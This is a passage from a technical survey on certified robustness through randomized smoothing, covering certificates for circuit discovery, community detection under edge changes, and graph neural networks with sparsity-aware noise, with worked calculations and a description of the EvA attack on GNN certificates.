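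The paper's theorem is slightly stronger than its proof supports. Under the theorem, a component certified as in or out would get the same decision on any example set within r edits. The proof establishes only that the majority decision would be the same. A component that drops from 95% to 55% still has a majority but is below τ, so the method would abstain on it if run again on the edited set. The rediscovered circuit could then be missing that component, although a certified component can't switch from a majority for inclusion to a majority for exclusion.

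On ImageNet, Anani and colleagues used 50 photographs for each of 100 classes and tested how well a network recognized a class when they switched off everything outside that class's circuit. The certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the components, while the ordinary ones reached 83% with 70% of them. The full network reached 78%. These figures don't show that a circuit can tell classes apart, because each test used only images of the circuit's own class, so a network that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile images.

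The certified radius in these image experiments was a single edit. For the language model GPT-2, it was as high as 59 edits, but that required deleting 99% of the 100 prompts per task, which left each run of the discovery algorithm with only one prompt on average.

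## Community detection when edges are added or removed

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect some of them. In a social network, the nodes are users and the edges are friendships. Community detection divides the nodes into groups, called communities, with many edges within each group and few between groups. Members of a community in a social network may share an interest, an occupation or a home town.

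An attacker can manipulate community detection by adding or deleting edges, which is called a structural perturbation. On a social network, the attacker might create fake accounts or take over real ones, then change the friendships among them. Earlier defences had no proof of robustness. In *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) used smoothing to derive what they describe as the first certificate for community detection.

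The attacks considered here target a chosen set of nodes, called the victim nodes. In a splitting attack, the algorithm initially puts the victim nodes in one community, and the attacker tries to divide them among several. In a merging attack, the victim nodes start in different communities, and the attacker tries to bring them into one.

### One yes-or-no question

Smoothing works by counting outputs as votes, which is hard to do when each output is a division of a graph into communities. A large graph has so many possible divisions that two noisy copies will rarely produce the same one, so no division would win a majority. Voting separately on each node's community doesn't work either, because the algorithm numbers the communities arbitrarily, and community 3 in one run may be community 8 in the next.

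Jia, Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by fixing the victim nodes in advance and checking whether the algorithm puts all of them in the same community in each noisy graph. A function f returns 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The smoothed answer is 1 if f returns 1 on more than half of the noisy graphs, and 0 otherwise. A certificate for the answer 1 rules out a splitting attack, and a certificate for the answer 0 rules out a merging attack, up to a number of edge changes that the paper calls the certified perturbation size.

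The community detection algorithm, combined with a check of whether the victim nodes share a community, serves as the base classifier f, although the algorithm itself assigns no labels and needs no training. Any algorithm works, including one that produces overlapping communities, since f can return 1 whenever some community contains all the victim nodes. The algorithm may also be randomized, because the Neyman-Pearson lemma also covers random functions.

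The question has only two possible answers, so the more likely answer stays the prediction as long as its probability stays above 0.5. The proof therefore needs only a lower bound on that probability. It needs no upper bounds and does not group competing answers as the top-k certificate does.

### Noise that flips edges

Gaussian noise has no meaning for edges, so Jia, Wang and colleagues use noise that turns a graph into another ordinary graph. The noise keeps the connection status of each pair of nodes with probability β and flips it with probability 1 − β, independently of the other pairs. A flip deletes an existing edge or adds a missing one.

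Useful values of β lie between 0.5 and 1. A lower β means more noise, as a larger σ does. At β = 0.5, each pair of nodes is equally likely to be connected or unconnected in the noisy graph, which therefore contains no information about the original.

Lee and colleagues derived a certificate for a more general form of this noise at about the same time. Their noise, which did worse than ablation on images, keeps each value with a fixed probability and otherwise randomly replaces it with one of K others. When K = 1, each input has only two possible values, and this is the edge-flip noise. Both certificates are tight, so they give the same certified perturbation size for a yes-or-no question about a graph.

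### Counting over the attacked pairs

The size of an attack, l, is the number of node pairs whose connection status it changes. The likelihood-ratio regions group noisy graphs by how much more likely the noise is to produce them from the original graph than from the attacked one.

A pair that the attacker leaves alone has the same status in both graphs, so it is equally likely to end up with any given status after the noise. It has no effect on the ratio, and only the l attacked pairs matter. Suppose the noisy graph matches the original graph on j of these pairs. Each pair has only two possible statuses, so the noisy graph matches the attacked graph on the other l − j. To produce it from the original graph, the noise must keep j of the attacked pairs and flip l − j. From the attacked graph, it must flip j and keep l − j. The noisy graph is therefore

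(β / (1 − β))^(2j − l)

times as likely to come from the original graph as from the attacked one.

All noisy graphs with the same j form one likelihood-ratio region, so there are l + 1 regions however large the graph is. There are C(l, j) ways to choose the j matching pairs, which gives each region's share of the noisy graphs:

share from the original graph = C(l, j) · β^j · (1 − β)^(l − j)

share from the attacked graph = C(l, j) · β^(l − j) · (1 − β)^j

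Jia, Wang and colleagues derive the same shares with a longer calculation. For a graph with n pairs, they define 2n + 1 regions, most of which are empty, and write each share as a sum that also counts the flips among the n − l untouched pairs. The terms for those pairs add up to 1 by the binomial theorem, so they can be left out.

Counting over only the attacked pairs makes the computation much easier. An attack on 14 pairs, for example, gives 15 regions. Lee and colleagues count over all the input values, and some of the resulting probabilities are too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so they use exact arithmetic with very large integers. This takes less than a second per attack size and noise level on MNIST but about four days on ImageNet.

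The worst-case bound comes from the same greedy filling as in the example with three groups at the start of the report. Let p be the lower bound on the probability of the winning answer before the attack. The worst-case algorithm fills the regions in order from j = l downwards until their shares from the original graph add up to p. It usually fills only part of the last region, which we can call j*. The bound after the attack is then

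(attacked shares of all regions with j > j*) + (p − original shares of those regions) × (attacked share of j* / original share of j*)

The certificate covers an attack on l pairs if this bound is above 0.5. The bound depends on how many pairs are attacked, but not on which pairs they are or whether the attacker adds or deletes edges. Checking one attack of each size is therefore enough, and the certified perturbation size is the largest l for which the bound is above 0.5.

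### A worked example with β = 0.7

Suppose the algorithm puts two victim nodes in the same community on at least 90% of noisy graphs, and the noise leaves each pair of nodes as it was, connected or unconnected, with probability 0.7.

An attack on one pair of nodes divides the possible noisy graphs into those that match the original graph on that pair and those that do not. Adding noise produces a match 70% of the time from the original graph and 30% of the time from the attacked graph. Before the attack, 90% of noisy graphs group the two nodes being certified together. In the worst case, matching graphs supply 70 of those 90 percentage points, which fall to 30 after the attack. The other 20 points come from non-matching graphs, which are 7/3 times as likely after the attack, so they rise to 46.7. The two nodes therefore stay together in at least 76.7% of noisy graphs. This is above 50%, so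 one edge change cannot separate them.

An attack on two pairs gives three regions:

| Attacked pairs that match the original | Share from the original graph | Share from the attacked graph |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49% | 9% |
| One | 42% | 42% |
| Neither | 9% | 49% |

The first region supplies 49 points and contributes 9% after the attack. The second region supplies the other 41 points and contributes 41%, because both shares are equal there. The total is exactly 50%, and a tie does not certify anything. A lower bound of 0.90 therefore certifies one edge change.

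With a lower bound of 0.99, the answer keeps at least 59.2% of the vote after seven changes but may fall to 48.7% after eight, so the certified perturbation size is 7. The next table gives the value the lower bound must exceed for several attack sizes and noise levels.

| Pairs changed | β = 0.6 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.786 | 0.944 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.994 |
| 3 | 0.747 | 0.906 | 0.9993 |
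| 7 | 0.850 | 0.983 | above 0.99999 |
| 8 | 0.868 | 0.990 | above 0.99999 |

More noise lowers the required probability, but it also makes the algorithm less consistent, so the answer may not reach even the lower figure.

### Estimating the answer

Jia, Wang and colleagues bound the winning answer's probability as in the single-label case, with a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. But they use the same sample to choose the answer and to bound its probability, whereas Cohen and colleagues draw a new sample for the bound. Reusing the sample is harmless when there are only two answers, because the wrong answer can win by chance only when the vote is close, and a close vote is not enough to certify robustness to any edge change.

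At β = 0.7 and α = 0.001, the votes for one answer among 10,000 noisy graphs translate into certified perturbation sizes as follows:

| Votes for the answer | Lower bound | Edge changes certified |
|---|---|---|
| 9,200 | 0.911 | 3 |
| 9,900 | 0.987 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 14 |

With 10,000 samples, the method can certify at most 14 edge changes, because certifying 15 requires a probability above 0.9994. With 100,000 unanimous samples, the limit would rise to 21. The noise parameter β affects the limit much more. With 10,000 samples, the limit is 2 at β = 0.9 and roughly 60 at β = 0.6.

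A single run of the algorithm shows whether the nodes in any given set share a community, so the same 10,000 noisy graphs can be used to certify thousands of victim sets. Making all the certificates hold at once would require dividing α among them, as SimuEM does for labels.

### The cost of using Gaussian noise anyway

Gaussian noise can be applied to edges by representing an edge as 1 and a missing edge as 0, adding the noise, and treating any result above 0.5 as an edge. Lee and colleagues note that this is equivalent to keeping each pair's value with probability β = Φ(0.5/σ) and flipping it otherwise. The Gaussian certificate then converts as it does for few-pixel attacks, and covers l edge changes if √l is below its radius.

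The resulting certificate is valid but never better than the one derived directly from the flips. Rounding discards most of the information in the noisy values, so the base classifier cannot use it. The Gaussian certificate still assumes the worst case over all functions of the unrounded values, including those that use the discarded information.

A β of 0.7 corresponds to a σ of about 0.95. For an answer with probability 0.99, the Gaussian radius is 0.95 × 2.33, or about 2.2. Its square is 4.9, so the Gaussian certificate covers four edge changes, compared with seven for the direct certificate. Lee and colleagues found a similar gap on black-and-white MNIST digits. For the same smoothed network, the average certified radius was 3.46 pixels with the discrete certificate and 1.80 with the Gaussian one. Training a network on unrounded Gaussian noise raised the Gaussian average only to 2.38.

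### An algorithm that looks only at the attacked pairs

Jia, Wang and colleagues prove that their certificate is tight by constructing a worst-case community detection algorithm for any attack larger than the certified size. This algorithm puts the victim nodes together whenever enough of the attacked pairs have their original status, and it ignores every other edge, including those between the victim nodes. Real algorithms use all the edges around a node, and a few changes elsewhere in the graph would usually affect them little.

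The amount of robustness that goes unproved depends on the case, and Lee and colleagues measured it in two cases. On the black-and-white digits, they tried every possible attack on one or two pixels. The smoothed network classified 95.4% of digits correctly under all one-pixel attacks, while its certified accuracy was 92.1%. For two pixels, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%, so the gap grew from 3.3 to 15.2 percentage points.

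The second case used decision trees that predict a chemical property of molecules from 1,024 yes-or-no features. Each feature appears at most once in a tree, so the exact worst attack can be computed. The exact worst-case probability differed from the general bound by 0.36 on average for one changed feature and by 0.40 for two. Knowing how the base classifier works can therefore give a much tighter bound. Jia, Wang and colleagues suggest using such knowledge of the community detection algorithm as future work.

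### Which pairs receive the noise

Most pairs of nodes in a real network have no edge, so noise that flips 30% of all pairs (β = 0.7) would add far more false edges than the number of real edges it leaves. The smallest network in the experiments has 1,005 nodes, about 504,500 pairs and 25,571 edges. The noise would leave about 17,900 of those edges and add about 143,700 false ones. The network of computer scientists has 317,080 nodes and about one million edges, and the noise would add about 15 billion more. No algorithm could find the original communities in such a graph, and storing 10,000 copies of it would be impractical.

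Jia, Wang and colleagues describe a graph as a list of n node pairs and add noise to every pair, but they don't state which pairs the list contains. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper by the same four researchers, suggests the answer by explaining that the list can be limited to the pairs an attacker can modify. If the attacker can change only one node's edges, for example, the list contains only the pairs that include that node.

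In the community detection experiments, the attacker controls 100 randomly chosen nodes and changes only the edges among them. These nodes form 4,950 pairs. The noise was most likely confined to those pairs, in which case it would add at most about 1,500 edges.

Limiting the noise to pairs that the attacker can change does not weaken the proof. The other pairs cancel in the likelihood ratio whether or not they receive noise, so the required probabilities in the table stay the same. With less noise, the algorithm is also more likely to reach those probabilities.

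The certificate then covers only changes to the listed pairs, so the defender has to know in advance which nodes an attacker might control. Considering only edges among those nodes is also a strong restriction, since a fake account on a social network can send friend requests to real users too. In the smallest network, 100 attackers who could connect to anyone would have 95,450 pairs to choose from. Noise on all of them would flip about 28,600, more than the number of edges in the whole network. The next section describes noise that rarely adds edges, which reduces this problem.

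### Experiments on three networks

Jia, Wang and colleagues tested their method with the Louvain algorithm, a popular community detection algorithm from 2008. It starts with each node in its own community and repeatedly moves nodes, and then whole communities, into neighbouring ones whenever this raises the modularity. Modularity measures how many more edges lie inside the communities than one would expect if each node kept its number of edges but the edges were placed at random.

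The three networks come with known communities, which serve as the ground truth:

| Network | Nodes | Edges | Communities | An edge connects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1,005 | 25,571 | 42 | Members of a research institution who email each other |
| DBLP | 317,080 | 1,049,866 | 13,477 | Computer scientists who have written a paper together |
| Amazon | 334,863 | 925,872 | 75,149 | Products that customers often buy together |

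In the Email network, the communities are the institution's departments.

For splitting attacks, the researchers drew two sets of victim nodes from every community that was large enough. For merging attacks, they drew 1,000 sets, with each node in a set from a different community. In computing certified accuracy, they counted a smoothed answer as correct if it matched the ground truth. The default settings were β = 0.7, 10,000 noisy graphs, a confidence level of 99.9% and two victim nodes per set. With these settings, the sampling limit forces certified accuracy to zero on any network for attacks on 15 or more pairs.

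The paper plots certified accuracy against attack size and discusses the trends rather than individual values. A larger β gave higher accuracy without an attack, but accuracy fell faster as the attack grew. The table of required probabilities explains the faster drop, since at β = 0.9 the algorithm must give the same answer on almost all noisy graphs for that answer to be certified against even two edge changes.

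Using more noisy graphs raised the curves, and a higher confidence level lowered them slightly. Above a certain confidence level, the differences were negligible. The effect is small because the sampling limit changes little with confidence. Lowering the confidence from 99.9% to 99% raises the largest certifiable attack only from 14 pairs to 16.

With more victim nodes, certified accuracy fell for splitting attacks and rose for merging attacks. Both effects follow from the definition of f, which returns yes only if all the victim nodes are in the same community. This is less likely for a larger set, so yes becomes harder to certify and no becomes easier.

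The higher accuracy for merging attacks therefore comes with a weaker guarantee. If ten victim nodes belong to ten different communities, an answer of "no" means only that the algorithm doesn't put all ten in the same community. An attacker could merge nine of them without changing the answer. To guarantee that all ten stay apart, one would have to certify each of the 45 pairs separately.

The random choice of attackers also makes the test easier on the two large networks than on Email. In Email, 100 random nodes are a tenth of the network and should have about 250 edges among them. In DBLP, 100 random nodes usually have no edges among them, and a typical victim set is far from all of them, so changing edges among these nodes would rarely affect the victims even without smoothing. A determined attacker would try to control nodes close to the victims, and the experiments don't measure how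 large the certificates would be in that case.

In the large networks, noise on the attackers' pairs at β = 0.7 also gives each of the 100 attackers about 30 new neighbours, while the average node in DBLP has fewer than seven. The attackers therefore become a dense cluster in every noisy graph, which could disturb nearby communities but would probably not affect most of the network.

### From answers to communities

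Users of community detection normally want the communities themselves, but the smoothed method only provides an answer to one question about one set of nodes. Jia, Wang and colleagues say it is an open problem how to turn such answers into communities.

Combining the smoothed answers for every pair of nodes may fail, because the answers can contradict each other. Suppose the algorithm puts three nodes A, B and C together on 20% of noisy graphs, only A and B together on 40%, and only B and C together on the other 40%. A and B are then together on 60% of the graphs, and so are B and C, but A and C are together on only 20%. The smoothed answers are that A belongs with B and B belongs with C, but A does not belong with C, which is impossible if communities don't overlap.

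Such contradictions among three nodes can occur only when the votes are fairly close. If A and B are together on more than 75% of noisy graphs, and B and C are too, then all three are together on more than half. At β = 0.7, certifying even one edge change requires at least 78.6%, so if A and B are certified as together, and B and C are too, the majority vote on the unattacked graph also puts A and C together. Longer chains of nodes can still produce a contradiction, because each added link can break on a further share of the noisy graphs.

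Jia, Wang and colleagues sketch another way to build communities. Their procedure starts a community with a random node. For each remaining node, it estimates the probability that the algorithm groups that node with each current member under noise. The node joins if the average of these probabilities is above a threshold. When no more nodes qualify, the procedure starts a new community from one of the nodes left over. They did not test the procedure, and their theorem doesn't cover the resulting communities. They also think these communities might be less accurate than those the original algorithm finds on the unmodified graph.

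Another difficulty is that changing the graph can change the correct communities. A slightly perturbed photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a classifier should return the same label. But a graph's edges are the evidence for its communities, and sometimes they define them. If enough people in one department start working with another, the two may become a single community, and an algorithm that still separated them would be wrong. Jia, Wang and colleagues therefore say that the certified perturbation size should not be too large, but they leave open what size would suit a particular application.

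The number of changed edges is only a rough measure of how much the communities change. Fourteen new edges among strangers in a network of 300,000 people change very little, but the same number could join two groups of five into one. The certificate treats both cases alike because it depends only on the number of changes.

### Certificates for other kinds of clustering

A brief literature search in October 2026 found no later certificate for communities in a graph. Two related papers cover clustering data points, where the input is a set of numerical measurements that the attacker changes.

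*Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* (2025) studies convex clustering, which finds groups by solving an optimization problem with a single best solution. The paper gives two conditions on the perturbed data that together guarantee the clusters stay the same. Unlike the smoothing certificate for graphs, this guarantee covers the whole division of the data, but it applies only to convex clustering. The guarantee also assumes well-separated clusters, and the paper acknowledges that practical problems may not satisfy its assumptions.

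*Adversarially robust clustering with optimality guarantees* (2023) bounds how many points its algorithm assigns to the wrong cluster. The bound assumes that the data come from a statistical model whose cluster centres are far enough apart relative to the random variation around them. A smoothing certificate, by contrast, applies to one given graph and needs no assumption about how that graph was generated.

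## Noise that respects sparse graphs, and certificates for graph neural networks

A graph neural network (GNN) labels the nodes of a graph or the whole graph. Each node starts with features, which are numbers that describe it. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers, an edge means one paper cites the other, and the features record which words appear in each paper's abstract. Every layer of the GNN combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after two layers a node also carries information from its neighbours' neighbours. In node classification, the GNN uses the final numbers to predict a label for each node, such as a paper's research area. In graph classification, it pools all the nodes' numbers to predict one label for the graph, such as whether a chemical compound causes mutations in bacteria.

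An attacker who adds or deletes edges changes which nodes the GNN combines. Most papers in a citation network have only a few neighbours, so a few false edges to papers from another field may change a paper's predicted label.

### Edge-flip noise for any GNN

Wang and colleagues smooth GNNs with the edge-flip noise from community detection, which keeps the status of each pair of nodes with probability β and flips it otherwise. The likelihood-ratio regions stay the same, but a GNN may have many labels, so the top label's probability can be below one half. The certificate therefore uses a lower bound p_A on the top label's probability and an upper bound p_B on the probability of every other label.

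The worst-case bound for the top label comes from filling the regions in the usual order, and the bound for the strongest rival comes from filling them in reverse order.

Suppose β = 0.7, p_A = 0.80 and p_B = 0.05, and an attacker changes two pairs. The top label keeps at least 40% of the vote, and no rival can get more than 27%, so the label is safe. A certificate that required a majority would need p_A above 0.90 for the same attack.

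Wang and colleagues estimate the bounds with SimuEM and prove that the certificate is tight. They tested node classification on citation networks, including Cora, which has 2,708 papers in seven research areas. The GNN was a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard type that takes a weighted average over each node's neighbours. For graph classification, they used a graph isomorphism network on benchmarks including MUTAG, a set of 188 chemical compounds. With 50,000 noisy graphs, the certified accuracies were:

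| Benchmark | 5 edges changed | 10 edges | 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (nodes) | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| MUTAG (graphs) | 45% | 45% | 40% |

The Cora experiment lets the attacker change only the connections of the node being classified. Each node is a paper with 2,707 possible connections, about four of them real. At the default β of 0.7, noise confined to these connections would give a paper about 810 false neighbours and leave about three of its real ones. To be certified against 15 changes at this noise level, a paper must get the same label on more than 99% of the noisy graphs, even though its false neighbours differ each time. If the 49% comes from the default noise, the smoothed GNN's labels for the certified papers must have depended very little on their own connections.

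On MUTAG, a program that always returned the more common of the two labels would be right for at least half of the compounds, and no attack could change its answer. The certified accuracies are lower than that, although the test set has only about 19 graphs. A 15-edge attack is also very large for compounds that average 18 atoms. Adding or removing 15 bonds produces a different compound, whose correct label may also differ.

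### What a 1% flip rate does to a sparse graph

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, argue that noise with a single flip probability is unsuitable for graphs. Their example is Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges. Flipping 1% of all pairs adds about 79,000 random edges, or about 28 per node, while the average node has about six real neighbours.

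The figure of 79,000 counts each pair of nodes twice, once in each direction. Counting each pair once gives about 39,500 false edges, which is still five times the number of real ones. Each node gets 28 false neighbours either way.

A 1% flip rate is also too low for a useful certificate. Certifying robustness to a single change requires a label probability above 99.5%, and two changes require more than 99.99%. A higher rate would lower these requirements but add more false edges.

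Wang and colleagues can avoid some of this damage by adding noise only to one node's connections, but the certificate then covers only attacks on those connections. Bojchevski and colleagues want to cover changes anywhere in the graph, including edges between a node's neighbours, so they have to add noise to every pair of nodes.

### Separate probabilities and separate budgets

Sparsity-aware noise deletes each existing edge with probability p₋ and adds each missing edge with a much smaller probability p₊. In one experiment on Cora-ML, p₋ is 0.4 and p₊ is 0.00002, so the noise deletes about 3,200 of the graph's 7,981 edges and adds about 79 false ones. Most of the edges in each noisy graph are therefore real.

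They also give the attacker two budgets, r_a for added edges and r_d for deleted edges. A certificate for r_a = 1 and r_d = 3, for example, covers every attack that adds at most one edge and deletes at most three. Only attacks that use both budgets in full need to be checked, because these include the worst case. Covering any four changes would require checking all five ways of dividing them between additions and deletions.

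Separate budgets are useful because one kind of attack can be much harder than the other. On a social network, for example, a fake account can usually create connections more easily than it can remove a friendship between two other people.

### Why the number of regions does not depend on the graph

The noise now depends on the input graph. If an attacker adds an edge, the noise deletes it with probability p₋, whereas in the original graph the noise would have created that edge with probability p₊. The likelihood ratios are therefore less obvious than with a single flip probability.

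Pairs that the attacker leaves alone still cancel out, because they have the same status in both graphs. For an attacked pair, the ratio depends on whether its status in the noisy graph matches the original graph or the attacked one. The table shows how many times likelier each outcome is under the original graph:

| Attack on the pair | Noisy graph matches the original | Noisy graph matches the attacked graph |
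|---|---|---|
| Edge added | (1 − p₊) / p₋ | p₊ / (1 − p₋) |
| Edge deleted | (1 − p₋) / p₊ | p₋ / (1 − p₊) |

In both rows, dividing the last entry by the one before it gives

p₊p₋ / ((1 − p₊)(1 − p₋))

So whenever an attacked pair changes from matching the original to matching the attacked graph, the likelihood ratio is multiplied by this same factor, whether the attacker added or deleted the edge. Let q be the number of attacked pairs on which the noisy graph differs from the original. All noisy graphs with the same q have the same likelihood ratio, which is

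((1 − p₊)/p₋)^r_a · ((1 − p₋)/p₊)^r_d · (p₊p₋ / ((1 − p₊)(1 − p₋)))^q

q can be any integer from 0 to r_a + r_d, so there are r_a + r_d + 1 regions. Without the shared factor, one would have to count the differences among added and deleted edges separately, giving (r_a + 1)(r_d + 1) regions.

If p₊ + p₋ is below 1, the factor is also below 1, so the ratio falls as q rises. The greedy filling can then start at q = 0 and work upwards without sorting the regions.

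Earlier methods needed far more regions. The certificate of Lee and colleagues uses up to (d + 1)² regions for d input values. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, so this could mean 16 trillion regions. In the method of Wang and colleagues, the number of regions grows only in proportion to the number of pairs, but it would still be about 7.9 million for Cora-ML if the attacker could change any pair. The later method needs only six regions for an attack that adds two edges and deletes three, whatever the size of the graph.

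The same idea works when each entry of the input can take more than two values. On ImageNet photographs with 256 possible values per entry, it reproduced the certified accuracies of Lee and colleagues in 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days. Both times exclude running the classifier on the noisy images.

### Counting flips with unequal coins

The share of noisy graphs in each region is the probability that exactly q of the attacked pairs flip. If every pair has the same flip probability, the number of flips follows a binomial distribution. Under sparsity-aware noise, starting from the original graph, r_a of the attacked pairs flip with probability p₊ and r_d flip with probability p₋. The number of flips then follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes how many independent yes-or-no events occur when their probabilities may differ.

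With only two kinds of coin, one can split q into i flips among the r_a added edges and q − i among the r_d deleted ones, then sum over i:

Pr(q) = sum over i of C(r_a, i) · p₊^i · (1 − p₊)^(r_a − i) · C(r_d, q − i) · p₋^(q − i) · (1 − p₋)^(r_d − q + i)

Bojchevski and colleagues compute the same probabilities with a faster recursive formula.

For the attacked graph, the number of attacked pairs on which the noisy graph differs from the original also follows a Poisson-binomial distribution. A pair differs exactly when the noise leaves the attacker's change in place, which happens with probability 1 − p₋ for an added edge and 1 − p₊ for a deleted edge. These probabilities replace p₊ and p₋, respectively. Certifying a label amounts to a statistical test between the two distributions based on the number of differing pairs.

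### One addition and one deletion

Suppose p₊ = 0.001 and p₋ = 0.4, and the attacker adds an edge between A and B and deletes the edge between C and D. The original graph has only the edge C–D, and the attacked graph has only A–B. There are four possible outcomes for the two pairs after the noise:

| Edges in the noisy graph | q | Share from the original graph | Share from the attacked graph |
|---|---|---|---|
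| Only C–D | 0 | 59.94% | 0.04% |
| Neither | 1 | 39.96% | 39.96% |
| Both | 1 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Only A–B | 2 | 0.04% | 59.94% |

The two middle rows both have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they form a single region. This leaves three regions, which matches the formula r_a + r_d + 1.

If a label has a probability of at least 99% before the attack, then in the worst case that probability comes from all of the first region and 39.06 percentage points of the second. After the attack, these contribute 0.04% and 39.06%, so the label's probability may fall to 39.1% and the majority certificate fails.

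We find the required probability by filling the first two regions, which supply 99.96 points before the attack and 40.06 after it. Reaching one half takes another 9.94 points after the attack, which must come from the last region. Each point there before the attack becomes about 1,500 points after it, so an additional 0.007 points is enough. The label must therefore have a probability above 99.967%.

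### Why additions are harder to certify

The same calculation for other attacks shows how much easier deletions are to certify. The next table compares this noise with noise that flips every pair with probability 0.001. On Cora-ML, both would add about 3,900 false edges, but the sparsity-aware noise would delete about 3,200 real edges and the equal noise only eight. The figures are the label probabilities that a majority certificate requires:

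| Attack | p₊ = 0.001, p₋ = 0.4 | Both 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 deletion | 80.0% | 99.95% |
| 2 deletions | 92.0% | 99.99995% |
| 3 deletions | 96.8% | above 99.9999999% |
| 1 addition | 99.92% | 99.95% |
| 2 additions | 99.94% | 99.99995% |
| 1 of each | 99.97% | 99.99995% |

The sparsity-aware noise often deletes real edges, so a GNN that gives the same answer on most noisy graphs must already tolerate missing edges. But the noise adds any particular false edge to only about one graph in 1,000, so a GNN could change its answer whenever that edge appears with almost no effect on the vote. If an attacker added the edge, 60% of the noisy graphs would contain it.

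A lower p₊ preserves more of the graph but makes additions even harder to certify. At p₊ = 0.00002 and p₋ = 0.4, even a unanimous vote over a million noisy graphs could certify only two additions, compared with 12 deletions.

### Results for words and edges

Bojchevski and colleagues tested three kinds of GNN on Cora-ML and on PubMed, a larger citation network: the GCN; a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour; and APPNP, which predicts labels from each node's features and then spreads the predictions along the edges. They trained the networks on noisy graphs and used a million noisy copies for certification, at a 99% confidence level.

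They measured the certified ratio, the share of nodes whose prediction has a certificate. Unlike certified accuracy, this ratio includes wrong predictions that have a certificate.

The same noise works for node features. Each Cora-ML paper has 2,879 features, one for each word in the vocabulary, and an average abstract contains about 51 of these words. Flipping every feature with probability 0.1 would add about 283 false words to each paper. With p₊ = 0.01, the number of false words is only about 28. The table gives the average number of deleted or added words, anywhere in the network, against which a GCN's predictions were certified:

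| Noise | Deletions only | Additions only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flips, both 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Randomized ablation, 20% of entries kept | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The equal flip rate of 0.1 was the highest that kept reasonable accuracy. Sparsity-aware noise at p₋ = 0.8 and p₊ = 0.01 raised the radius more than sixfold for deletions and more than doubled it for additions. Bojchevski and colleagues report an even wider gap for edges but give no figures for it.

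Edges were harder to certify than words, and added edges were the hardest. GAT was the most robust to changed words, while APPNP was the most robust to changed edges, perhaps partly because its first step ignores them. Still, none of the networks was really robust to changes in the graph.

An attacker may change edges and words together. Bojchevski and colleagues give edges and words separate noise levels and budgets, then combine every edge region with every word region, so five edge regions and seven word regions, for example, give 35 combined regions. In one experiment, they set p₋ to 0.4 for edges and 0.6 for words, and p₊ to 0.00002 for both. The certificates were slightly worse than when only one kind of input could change.

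Certifying all the Cora-ML test nodes took less than 25 minutes, or about 0.54 seconds per node. One noisy graph gives a prediction for every node, so all nodes can share the same million graphs. Each node would need its own sample of graphs if the noise were confined to that node's connections.

Wang and colleagues' description of this certificate as tight only for two labels applies to the version that requires a majority. An appendix to the 2020 paper also gives a version with a separate upper bound for the strongest rival. The node classification experiments used that second version, which was usually slightly better.

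### Certifying a graph that someone may have attacked already

A certificate normally concerns future attacks on a clean graph. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that it can also apply to a graph that may already be corrupted, such as a downloaded social network with false edges. If the unknown clean graph is within the certificate's budgets of the downloaded one, the smoothed model's prediction is the same on both.

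If an attacker has added up to five edges to a graph, deleting those edges would recover the clean graph. A certificate for up to five deletions from the observed graph therefore guarantees that the smoothed GNN would give the same label on the clean graph, even if the defender doesn't know which edges are false. Protection against past additions thus requires a certificate for deletions, which is easier to obtain than one for additions.

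Noise that only deletes edges works especially well for this purpose. With p₊ = 0, a label is certified against r_d deletions if its probability is above

1 − p₋^r_d / 2

At p₋ = 0.8, certifying robustness to five edge deletions requires a probability above 83.6%. The same noise can never certify robustness to five additions. The original and attacked graphs can give the same noisy graph only if the noise deletes every added edge, which happens with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The GNN might return any label on the other noisy versions of the attacked graph. The limit is three additions, because 0.8³ is just above one half and 0.8⁴ is below it.

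A certificate that covers only edge deletions does not cover the clean graph if the attacker has also removed edges, because recovering the clean graph would require adding them back. The defender must also assume a limit on the number of changes the attacker has made.

The certificate compares the predictions of one fixed GNN on two graphs, so it does not account for how an attack changes training. If the GNN was trained on the attacked graph, the certificate guarantees what that GNN would predict on the clean graph, but a GNN trained on the clean graph might have predicted something else.

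### An attack that reduces the number of certificates

An attacker may also try to make predictions impossible to certify. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) develops an evolutionary attack that can do this. Most attacks on GNNs treat an edge as a number between 0 and 1 and use the gradient to estimate the effect of a tiny change. But an attacker has to add or delete a whole edge, and two changes together may have the opposite effect to each alone.

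EvA instead searches directly among sets of edge changes. It starts with random sets that fit the attack budget and measures the damage each one does. It keeps the best sets, combines parts of them into new ones, alters these at random, and repeats. The search concentrates on edges that touch the nodes under attack, and it stops aiming new edges at nodes whose labels have already changed.

On Cora-ML, EvA reduced the accuracy of an ordinary GCN to 53% with a budget of 5% of the edges connected to the test nodes. PRBCD, the best earlier gradient-based attack, reduced it to 66% with the same budget. Across the experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more on average.

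EvA's search needs only a score for each set of edge changes, so it can use the share of nodes that the defender can certify. This score would be hard to optimize with a gradient-based attack, because certification involves random sampling and a yes-or-no threshold. For sparsity-aware noise, a node's certificate depends only on its label probability, so EvA calculates the required probability once and searches for edge changes that push as many nodes as possible below it. To save time, it reuses the same noisy graphs throughout the search and draws new noise only for the node pairs it changes.

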